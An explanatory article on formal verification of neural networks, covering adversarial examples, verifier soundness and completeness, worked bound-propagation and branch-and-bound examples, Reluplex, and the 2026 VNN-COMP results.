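# Formal Verification of Machine Learning: Why No Guarantee Yet Covers All the Inputs a Model Should Handle

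## What would a guarantee about correctly processed inputs say?

Formal verification of machine learning is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained model behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (June 2017), Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot wrote that machine learning in adversarial settings needed "a guarantee characterizing the space of inputs that are processed correctly". They expected that guarantee would almost certainly rest on formal verification, but said that the field so far only knew how to test.

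*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, by Goodfellow, Patrick McDaniel and Papernot, gave a longer version of the blog's argument in the July 2018 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. In this version, the guarantee would describe the inputs that cause failures instead of those the model gets right. The two guarantees are equivalent if somebody knows which inputs the model is supposed to handle.

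### Models and adversarial examples

A trained model is a function, f. Given an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, it returns an output f(x), such as one class from a fixed list. People don't write the rule that connects x to f(x). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the right answers on a large collection of examples. The result approximates the mapping people had in mind. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe two boundaries in the space of inputs, one where the classes really divide and one where the model has learned to divide them. An attacker looks for inputs that lie between these boundaries.

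An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, show a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon with high confidence after a small, calculated change to the pixels. Attackers usually use the model's gradient to work out which change to a picture of an airplane, for example, would raise the probability of "cat", then alter the picture slightly in that direction. In the 2018 article, a stop sign altered in the same way looks unchanged to a person, but a neural network classifies it as a yield sign.

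The change to the input need not be small. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers to define an adversarial example as any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, where a mistake is judged against correct behaviour rather than human perception. His example is a phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material".

Attacks that succeed against a laboratory model do not reliably work on a car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four commercial vehicle models. An attack worked every time against certain functions, but 28 of the 30 combinations they tested showed no effect.

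Goodfellow and Papernot turned towards proof because the defences had a poor record. Adversarial training, one of the better defences, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model the right label for each. Models trained against fast, single-step attacks usually resisted further attacks of that kind but failed against slower, iterative ones. In the panda post, Goodfellow and Papernot compared this to a game of whack-a-mole.

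### Testing and verification

Testing means running a system under several conditions and watching for defects. Goodfellow and Papernot use "verification" to mean giving convincing reasons to believe that the system will behave properly across a wide variety of situations. This definition doesn't require a mathematical proof, though they expected the argument to be one.

Testing can show that at least a certain number of inputs make a model fail, but security needs a guarantee that at most a certain number do. Suppose an engineer runs a sign classifier on 10,000 photographs and counts 12 errors. At least 12 inputs make the classifier fail, and no number of further photographs can establish an upper limit. An attacker has no reason to choose from the engineer's 10,000 photographs. Goodfellow also points out that somebody who finds a single mistake can send the same input repeatedly. The classifier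 can then be wrong about everything this attacker shows it, even though its error rate on the test photographs is 0.12%.

All of this applies to other software too. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra told a NATO conference on software engineering in 1969 that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", a line that Goodfellow and Papernot quote. Dijkstra explained why in *Structured programming*, a working paper from August of that year. A program has so many possible inputs that sampling them cannot demonstrate correctness, so a proof has to depend on the text of the program alone. The number of possible inputs is even larger for images. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take about 10^7,398 different values.

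A neural network's counterpart to the program text is its architecture and weights (the numbers set by training), which together determine f completely. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the verification problem in its usual form, which is to decide whether a property ψ holds of f(x) for every x in some admissible set. In practice, a program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, an x in the set for which ψ fails. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property for the entire set.

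Goodfellow and Papernot held that traditional applications don't need such a guarantee, because testing on naturally occurring inputs is enough. They also conceded that the models of 2017 broke so easily that testing on unusual inputs still exposed the flaws. Verification would matter more as defences improved and attacks began to fail, because a failed attack could mean either a strong model or a weak attack.

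### Four sets of inputs

It helps to make the wanted guarantee exact. Take a classifier that reads traffic signs for a car, and consider four sets.

- X is the set of all possible inputs: every array of pixel values that the classifier can accept, including random static.
- L is the set of legal inputs, those the classifier is supposed to handle correctly, whether or not any dataset contains them. Here L holds every image of a road sign that the car ought to be able to read, at dusk, in snow, half behind a branch or with a sticker across one corner.
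- C is the set of correctly handled inputs, C = {x in L : f(x) meets the specification}. A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. For this classifier it could be "f(x) names the sign that the image shows".
- G is the set of certified inputs, for which somebody has proved correct handling or has proved a stated stand-in for it.

By definition, C is a subset of L, and L is a subset of X. A test set is a finite sample, usually from L, and Goodfellow and Papernot warn that L is often much larger than a typical benchmark's test set. The specification doesn't define correct behaviour for inputs outside L, much as many compilers have undefined behaviour for some inputs.

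The guarantee that Goodfellow and Papernot asked for then amounts to a large set G, a proof that G lies inside C, and a practical way to tell whether a new input belongs to G. Size matters because an empty G would also lie inside C. The membership check matters because the car processes images one at a time, and knowing that G exists helps the driver little if the software cannot tell whether the current image belongs to it.

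The definitions allow G to include inputs outside C, because verifiers prove a stand-in for correctness. The stand-in is most often local robustness, which means that the predicted class stays the same throughout one perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed small distance ε of a given input. If the classifier mistakes a particular stop sign for a yield sign, and makes the same mistake on every nearby image, a verifier can correctly prove local robustness there, and the misread sign enters G. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input and so earns a certificate at every point. If that class is "stop", G is all of X, while C contains only the stop signs.

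In the laboratory, researchers can use labels to check whether predictions are correct. They report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has also proved local robustness at a stated ε. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and a verifier proves local robustness for 600 of those and for 30 of the 100 misclassified images. Certified accuracy is 60%. In deployment, where there are no labels, 630 of a similar 1,000 images would have a certificate, and users couldn't tell which 30 of them were misclassified. Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable information a certification method can currently give a user is the absence of a certificate. This seems a little severe, since a certificate does rule out a change of class within ε of the input, but it is right about correctness. *Lipschitz Thinking*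 (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point from within the field: a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but certifying that it is correct would require access to the true answer at the moment of prediction, and no current approach comes close to providing that.

A practical membership check exists for stability but not for C. Brau and colleagues describe networks that return a prediction and a proven radius in a single run.

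### Local and global properties

Local robustness concerns one reference input, x. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the condition that every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε must receive the same class as x. Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, for instance the largest change to any single pixel. A proof covers only the inputs within ε of x, so a verifier has to start again for the next photograph.

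A global property covers a whole region of the input space. In Fukuda and colleagues' version of global robustness, if any two inputs x and x′ in the region lie within ε of each other, a chosen output of the network may differ by at most δ. They have in mind controllers such as adaptive cruise control, where similar readings from the road should never produce drastically different commands.

A classifier that distinguishes stop signs from yield signs cannot guarantee that any two inputs within a distance ε of each other receive the same class. Its answer has to change somewhere between the two kinds of sign, and two inputs on either side of that change can be arbitrarily close together. A weaker guarantee is possible if the model can abstain, meaning decline to answer. In the version that Cullen and colleagues describe, any two inputs within ε of each other must receive the same class unless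 the model abstains on at least one of them. The model then abstains on a strip of inputs between one class and the next.

Even global robustness does not ensure that the answers are right. A guarantee about C would have to be global and also concern correctness, which changes the form of the property. Within one ball around an image of a stop sign, the acceptable output is always "stop", so ψ can refer to f(x) alone. Across all of L, the acceptable output depends on the image, so the property has to relate x to f(x), and somebody has to specify, in a form a verifier can use, which arrays of pixels show a stop sign.

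### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown" for a property. It is sound if it never returns "true" for a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns "true" or "false".

Many verifiers are sound but incomplete because they approximate to save time. They compute a range that contains every output the network can produce on the set of inputs being checked, and usually some outputs it never produces. If the whole range is acceptable, the property holds. If part of it is not, the violation may be real or may come from the approximation, which Fukuda and colleagues call a false alarm. Running the network on a suspected counterexample shows whether it is real. If the network behaves properly on that input, the alarm was false, but whether the property holds for the whole set is still unknown.

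Completeness helps less in practice than in theory, because a complete verifier can run out of time and return no verdict, just as an incomplete one can. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that challenging properties often remain infeasible to solve within a reasonable computing budget, despite considerable progress on complete methods.

An unsound verifier damages G more than an incomplete one does. An incomplete verifier leaves out inputs that belong in G, so G is smaller than it could be. An unsound verifier admits inputs for which no valid proof exists, so membership in G no longer guarantees anything. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that completeness alone is worth little. It uses a narrower definition, under which a verifier is complete if it returns "true" for every true property. A program that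 searches for adversarial examples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete by this definition, but it is ordinary testing and is not sound.

### The limits named in 2017

Goodfellow and Papernot thought verification was at an early stage. The first system they described, by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, could handle only a single hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output), and its demonstrations used fewer than a dozen hidden units. A later system could handle full-sized image classifiers, but it relied on assumptions, such as that only a subset of the units mattered for each input. It could miss an adversarial example that violated those assumptions.

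Better engineering might fix that, but Goodfellow and Papernot also named two limits in what the verifiers were proving. Nobody can list all the points around which the class should stay constant, because nobody can anticipate every natural input. The perturbation balls are also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers keep them small so that human observers will agree that everything inside belongs to one class, but the true region is presumably larger and less regular in shape. Goodfellow and Papernot left open whether a theorem similar to "no free lunch", a result on the limits of learning algorithms, makes the full guarantee permanently impossible.

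## How does a verifier prove a property of a neural network?

A verifier takes a set of inputs, a network and a set of forbidden outputs, and checks whether any input in the set can produce a forbidden output. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) write the same query as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output, so the forbidden outputs are those that violate the postcondition.

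For local robustness, the input set is a perturbation ball around one image, and the forbidden outputs are those in which some other class scores at least as high as the original one. With ten classes, the verifier makes nine comparisons. It usually merges each comparison into the network's last layer by subtracting the other class's score from the original's. This difference is called the margin, and the property holds if every margin stays above zero throughout the ball.

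*Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) describes verification algorithms as combinations of a few techniques: pushing sets of values through the layers, encoding the network for a solver, and splitting the problem into smaller ones. All of them work on a network small enough to check by hand.

### A network with two ReLUs

Each layer of a typical network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies an activation function to each sum. Most networks in verification research use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). When z is positive, the ReLU is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The bend at z = 0 makes verification hard. Without activation functions, the whole network would be one linear function, and its largest value over a box of inputs could be found with a line of arithmetic.

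The worked example has one input, x, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and two ReLUs:

- p = ReLU(x)
- q = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- y = p − 2q

The property to prove is that y ≤ 0.6 for every x in [0, 1]. This input set is a perturbation ball with centre 0.5 and radius ε = 0.5.

We can show by hand that the property is true. When x is at most 0.5, q is 0 and y = x. Above 0.5, y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x. The output therefore rises to 0.5 and then falls back to 0. We can't graph an image classifier with 3,072 inputs this way, so a verifier has to prove its properties from the weights alone.

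### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take.

1. x lies in [0, 1], so p also lies in [0, 1].
2. x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so q lies in [0, 0.5].
3. −2q lies in [−1, 0], so y = p − 2q lies in [−1, 1].

The bound y ≤ 1 is correct, but too weak to prove y ≤ 0.6. For y to reach 1, p would have to be 1 while q was 0. But p is 1 only when x is 1, and q is 0 only when x is at most 0.5. The intervals don't capture the fact that p and q depend on the same x, which is why Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls this method "non-relational". The overestimates usually get worse in deeper networks, because each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's overestimates.

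### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation encloses each ReLU between straight lines, so the bound on the output is still a function of the input x. A widely used version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

CROWN starts with the range of each ReLU's input. The input to p is x, which is never negative here, so p is always active and equals x exactly. The input to q is z = x − 0.5, which runs from −0.5 to 0.5. This makes q undecided ("unstable" in the literature), meaning it is active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others. Only undecided ReLUs need an approximation.

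Suppose the input z of an undecided ReLU ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it. Over that range, two lines enclose ReLU(z):

- ReLU(z) ≥ az, for any slope a between 0 and 1
- ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the line that joins the function's two end points

An upper bound on y needs a lower bound on q, because q enters y with a negative weight. Replacing q with a(x − 0.5) gives

y ≤ x − 2a(x − 0.5) = (1 − 2a)x + a.

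The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its largest value is at one end of [0, 1]. It equals a at x = 0 and 1 − a at x = 1. With a = 0 or a = 1, the bound is y ≤ 1. With a = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 for every x, so the bound is y ≤ 0.5, which proves the property. Any slope a from 0.4 to 0.6 also proves it.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs and replaces each undecided ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. This gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and CROWN repeats the step until it reaches the input. If ε limits the change to each pixel, the smallest value of the resulting linear function over the perturbation ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

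The method also needs the bounds l and u for every hidden unit, which it finds by treating each unit in turn as the output. For m layers of n units, the total computation grows polynomially, as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

CROWN sets the lower line's slope to a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. For q, u and |l| are equal, so every slope leaves the same area. The rule gives a = 1, and CROWN fails to prove y ≤ 0.6. An older method, Fast-Lin, would prove it, because it gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l), which here is 0.5. This is a quirk of the symmetrical example, and on the larger networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, CROWN certified distances up to 26% greater than Fast-Lin did.

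A program can also search for the slope. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adjust every a by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. Researchers call this optimised form α-CROWN. On the worked network, a search that starts at a = 1 and moves in steps of 0.1 completes the proof after four steps, at a = 0.6. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a bad search can leave the bound loose but cannot make the verifier unsound.

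Before α-CROWN, verifiers that needed tight bounds usually relied on linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The constraints q ≥ 0, q ≥ x − 0.5 and the upper line together enclose q in a triangle. On the worked network, linear programming finds y ≤ 0.5 without any search over slopes. But it is slow on large networks, and it keeps the ranges of the hidden units fixed while it optimises the output, whereas adjusting the slopes in α-CROWN tightens those ranges too. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN could produce tighter bounds than linear programming and compute them ten to a hundred times faster.

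### Zonotopes and other shapes

Another family of methods comes from abstract interpretation, an established technique for analysing ordinary programs. The verifier starts with a geometric shape that contains the inputs and computes a new shape at each layer, so that the final shape contains every possible output. If the shapes are boxes, this is interval arithmetic again. A zonotope is a more flexible shape, in which each quantity is a constant plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1.

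On the worked network, x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁, so the input to q is 0.5e₁. Albarghouthi's rule for an undecided ReLU encloses it in a parallelogram whose long sides have slope u/(u − l). A new variable, e₂, accounts for the parallelogram's height:

q = 0.125 + 0.25e₁ + 0.125e₂

Since p = x, the output is y = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ − 2q = 0.25 − 0.25e₂. The e₁ terms cancel, and y lies in [0, 0.5], which is its true range.

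The same cancellation helps with classification. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, two classes have scores 2 + e₁ and 4 + e₁ + e₂. As intervals these are [1, 3] and [2, 6], which overlap, so interval arithmetic cannot prove which class wins. Subtracting the first zonotope from the second leaves 2 + e₂, which is at least 1, so the second class always wins.

Polyhedra can have any shape with flat faces and no dents, and can fit a ReLU even more closely, but the verifier then has to solve a linear program to compute a bound. The verifiers PyRAT and CORA still rely on zonotopes, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verifiers.

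### Branch and bound

Often the best available lines still leave the bound too loose. The verifier can then split the problem into cases and bound each case separately. Suppose it has tried only a = 1 on the worked network and is stuck at y ≤ 1. It splits on the state of q:

- If q is inactive, x < 0.5 and q = 0. Then y = x, which is below 0.5.
- If q is active, x ≥ 0.5 and q = x − 0.5. Then y = 1 − x, which is at most 0.5.

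The network is exactly linear in each half, and the two halves cover all of [0, 1], so the property holds.

Branch and bound repeats this process. The verifier computes bounds for each subproblem, sets aside the subproblems it has proved, and splits the rest again. It ends with a proof when it has verified every subproblem, or with a refutation as soon as one of them yields a counterexample (*Closing the Loop*, 2026). *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best complete verifiers all work this way.

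Splitting a ReLU may not improve the bound when the verifier uses plain bound propagation, and in the worked network it doesn't. In the active case, bound propagation replaces q with x − 0.5 but ignores the condition x ≥ 0.5. It then maximises 1 − x over the whole of [0, 1] and gets 1 at x = 0, which is outside this half. In the inactive case it maximises x and gets 1 again, so the bound is no better than before the split. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such bounds can stay undecided even after splitting every ReLU. When their verifier gets stuck, it calls a linear programming solver, which does include the conditions.

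Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a cheaper remedy, which is to add a multiple of the condition to the bound. In the active half x − 0.5 is never negative, so for any β ≥ 0,

y ≤ 1 − x + β(x − 0.5).

With β = 1, x cancels and the bound is y ≤ 0.5, even if x ranges over all of [0, 1]. The inactive half works the same way with 0.5 − x. As with the slopes, every permitted β gives a sound bound, and the verifier uses gradient steps to search for a good one. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after these two sets of adjustable numbers, which it combines.

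A verifier can also split the input set, which can make even interval arithmetic precise enough to prove a property. On the pieces [0, 0.6], [0.6, 0.8] and [0.8, 1], intervals give y ≤ 0.6, y ≤ 0.6 and y ≤ 0.4, which proves the property. Weaker bounds need more pieces, but each piece takes less computation. Agate, another entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, combines intervals with input splitting. The approach suits networks with few inputs. For an image with 3,072 inputs, halving each input's range once would make 2^3,072 boxes, so verifiers for image networks mostly split ReLUs.

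### Why the number of cases doubles, and what GPUs change

Splitting one undecided ReLU makes two subproblems. If a different ReLU is still undecided in both, splitting it makes four. In general, n undecided ReLUs can lead to 2^n subproblems. Ten can lead to 1,024, and 300 can lead to about 2 × 10^90, which is more than any computer could work through.

Verifiers rarely have to build the whole tree. A branch ends as soon as its bound is good enough, even if many of its ReLUs are still undecided. Some combinations of states are also impossible. If x in the worked network could range over [−1, 1], both p and q would be undecided, but only three of the four combinations could occur, because q cannot be active while p is inactive. Splitting on q would therefore also settle p in the half where q is active. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how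 verifiers recompute the bounds after a split to slow the tree's growth, which remains exponential.

The order of the splits matters, especially near the top of the tree, where a poor choice duplicates work in every branch below. Davis and colleagues try out candidate splits before choosing one. In the verifier Marabou, they score each split as ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of other ReLUs that the two halves would settle. A split that settles five ReLUs on each side scores about 2.3, while one that settles nine on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8. Lopsided splits score lower because they leave one half nearly as hard as the original problem. Looking two splits ahead in this way solved up to 57% more instances than the existing rules, though the gain varied between benchmarks.

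Graphics processors (GPUs) greatly reduce the time each subproblem takes. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, the same operations used to run and train networks, so a GPU can bound hundreds of subproblems together. Linear programming solvers are hard to run in parallel this way. Xu and colleagues compared their GPU verifier with BaBSR, an earlier verifier that used linear programming, on the easier properties of one small image classifier. BaBSR averaged 585 branches and 522 seconds per property, while the GPU verifier averaged 2,589 branches and 12 seconds. The GPU verifier explored over four times as many branches but spent under 5 milliseconds on each, compared with about 0.9 seconds for BaBSR. Wang and colleagues later reported speedups of up to a thousandfold over linear programming.

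The doubling remains despite these gains. Xu and colleagues calculate that a GPU that bounds n subproblems at once can deepen the tree by log₂ n levels in one step, so their batch of 400 adds fewer than nine levels. In the worst case, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more undecided ReLUs in the same time. On the hard properties for the same classifier, their verifier went through nearly 97,000 branches on average and left 13% of the properties undecided after an hour each.

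### Exact encodings and Reluplex

The first complete verifiers translated the network and the forbidden outputs into one set of constraints, without approximation, and used a general solver to check whether any input could satisfy them all. If no input can, the property is proved.

Mixed-integer linear programming, which allows some variables to take only whole values, can encode an undecided ReLU exactly. The encoding adds a variable δ that is 0 when the ReLU is inactive and 1 when it is active. For q, with l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, the constraints are:

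- q ≥ 0 and q ≤ 0.5δ
- q ≥ x − 0.5 and q ≤ x − 0.5 + 0.5(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 0 forces q = 0 and x ≤ 0.5, while setting δ = 1 forces q = x − 0.5 and x ≥ 0.5. Adding the forbidden output, x − 2q > 0.6, makes the constraints impossible to satisfy in both cases, which proves y ≤ 0.6. The encoding needs l and u in advance, so even exact methods depend on bound propagation. Good bounds also remove variables. Kwiatkowska and Zhang encode a network with four ReLUs using only three δ variables, because the bounds already determine whether the fourth ReLU is active.

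Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. They can treat each ReLU as an "or" between its two states, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observed in *Reluplex* that this approach ran into the 2^n problem in practice as well as in theory, and worked only for very small networks. Reluplex postpones splitting each ReLU into cases. It extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear constraints that starts from a trial assignment of values and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU an input variable and an output variable, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function.

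On the worked network, such a search might start with x = 1 and q = 0. These values satisfy all the linear constraints and give y = 1, a forbidden output, but they violate the ReLU, which requires q = 0.5. Correcting q makes y = 0, which is no longer forbidden, so the solver has to adjust x or q again. If it repairs the same ReLU too many times, it splits on that ReLU, finds both cases impossible and reports that no counterexample exists.

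In a larger network, many ReLUs never need splitting, because the search settles the question without them. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified. Reluplex's running time is still exponential in the worst case, and the same paper proves that the general problem is NP-complete.

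Exact encodings now look less separate from branch and bound than they did in 2017. Reluplex bounds a relaxed problem and splits it into cases when necessary, so it is also a form of branch and bound. Its successor, Marabou, runs on CPUs. The current α,β-CROWN still passes smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver after tightening the bounds with α-CROWN.

### Proved, counterexample found or unknown

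These methods differ in whether they can show that a property is false. On the worked network, the property y ≤ 0.4 is false because the input x = 0.5 gives y = 0.5, but most of the methods cannot show this.

| Method | Upper bound on y | Is y ≤ 0.6? | Is y ≤ 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic, no splitting | 1 | unknown | unknown |
| Linear bounds, a = 1 | 1 | unknown | unknown |
| Linear bounds, a = 0.5 | 0.5 | proved | unknown |
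| Branch and bound | 0.5, reached at x = 0.5 | proved | counterexample found |
| Gradient search for a bad input | none | unknown | counterexample found |

Linear bounds with a = 0.5 give the right maximum, but on their own they don't show that any input reaches it. Branch and bound can refute the property because the network is exactly linear in each half, so the highest point of the line is the network's output for a real input. Gradient search, an ordinary attack, finds x = 0.5 but cannot determine whether y ≤ 0.6 always holds.

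Practical verifiers combine attacks with bounds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, first runs an attack, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all of them fail. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) tightens lower and upper bounds on the worst margin during branch and bound. Relaxations give the lower bound, and a second solver gives the upper bound by searching for actual inputs that reduce the margin. Because the second solver uses a formulation that any real input must satisfy exactly, a negative margin it finds is a valid counterexample.

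SobolBox, also in the 2026 contest, estimates the network's output range by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as proved if the estimated range contains no violation. In its own description, these verdicts are "high-confidence but unsound". A proof needs a range that contains the true range, but a range built from samples lies inside it. On the worked network, y ≤ 0.49 fails only for x between 0.49 and 0.51, and a hundred random inputs would all miss that interval about 13% of the time.

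The contest's files describe the counterexample a tool should look for, so "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means the property is proved and "sat" means it fails. The organisers check each "sat" answer by running the network on the submitted input, which since 2026 has had to meet the stated conditions exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10^−4, the tool gets its points, but the organisers do not use the answer to penalise tools that reported a proof. They cannot check an "unsat" answer this way because there is no single input to run. If two tools disagree, the one that reported "sat" has to produce a valid counterexample. If no tool can produce one, a mistaken proof may go unnoticed.

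## What had verifiers proved by late 2026?

By late 2026, verifiers could settle most of the questions researchers had posed about small control networks. They could also settle many questions about image classifiers, as long as no pixel changed by much. Most work on text still concerned small classifiers. The broadest evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verifiers held since 2020. Ladner and colleagues report the results for 2026, when 13 tools competed on 3,618 queries about 553 networks.

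### How the contest works

A query combines a network, a property and a time limit. Researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of related queries, and a benchmark enters the main ("regular") track if at least half of the participants vote for it. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool that guessed would need more than 15 correct answers for every wrong one to end with a positive score.

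The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools used a machine with one GPU and 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. The average time limit per query ranges from 20 seconds to an hour, depending on the benchmark. The results therefore show what a verifier can settle fairly quickly on modest hardware, and a team with more machines and more time could probably settle somewhat more.

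α,β-CROWN won. It had also won the smaller 2025 contest, with seven tools, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the regular track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

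The 94% describes a selected set of benchmark queries, so it doesn't estimate how much of machine learning a verifier can handle. Nearly a third of the queries come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose text classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters (the numbers set during training). Proposers also choose queries that are neither trivial nor hopeless. For two of the image benchmarks, for example, they removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify. A query counts as solved whether the verifier proves the property or refutes it, so a verifier can score high on a network that fails many of the properties tested.

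It is more useful to look at the benchmarks one at a time. These are α,β-CROWN's results on seven of them:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cersyve (control systems) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
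| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

### Networks with a handful of inputs

The ACAS Xu benchmark uses the 45 small collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex in 2017. Each network has five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible turn advisory. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, for a total of 186 queries.

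When researchers first ran these queries, some runs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query. PyRAT proved each of the first 36 in under three seconds. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware. The networks also suit input splitting because they have only five inputs, so halving the range of each one makes only 32 boxes.

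Each of the 139 proofs covers a whole region of possible encounters, including ones that nobody has recorded or simulated. That is closer to the guarantee Goodfellow and Papernot wanted than a proof about a perturbation ball around a photograph. But the ten properties cover only part of what the network should do. For example, a proof that it reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away doesn't show that it picks the right turn when the other aircraft is near. The other 47 queries, a quarter of the total, have counterexamples, meaning that the network breaks the property for at least one input. A new benchmark, which judging by its name concerns monotonicity, has another 50 queries about these networks, and all of them turned out to be false.

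The cersyve benchmark goes further and covers every state in a bounded state space. It concerns control tasks with two to six state variables. For each task, researchers train a network called a safety certificate, which marks out a set of states as safe. The verifier has to prove two things about the certificate:

- Every state in the marked set respects the task's safety constraints.
- A system that starts in the set, and follows its controller, never leaves it. Control engineers call this forward invariance.

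Together these imply that the system stays safe indefinitely. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12 queries, proving six and refuting six.

This is a global guarantee about correct behaviour, because "safe" here means staying within constraints written as inequalities. It's possible because the state space has few dimensions and the engineers can state exactly what they want. The proofs depend on a mathematical model of how the system moves. In a related benchmark, on the stability of a quadrotor drone's controller, that model is itself a small neural network trained to approximate the physics. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 queries and refuted the other 12. A proof about the approximation applies to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

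### Image classifiers and the number of pixels

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. This looks like the most impressive result in the table, but its significance depends on how many pixels could change in each query.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 "pixels". The larger number must count colour values, since VGG-16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. Ladner and colleagues do not give the value of ε or say how many pixels each query allows to change, so it is unclear how many of the 18 proofs cover changes across a whole image. α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 27 seconds on each of the first 15 queries, and between 17 and 19 minutes on each of the last three. Vibecheck proved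 one of those three, and no other tool proved any. Most of the queries therefore probably allow changes to relatively few pixels, and the last three probably allow many more.

A verifier can handle such a large network because the difficulty depends more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the number of parameters. If one pixel changes slightly, the input to almost every ReLU in VGG-16 barely changes and stays on the same side of zero. CROWN treats those ReLUs exactly, so the proof may need little or no splitting. If every pixel can change, far more ReLUs become undecided and the tree of cases grows.

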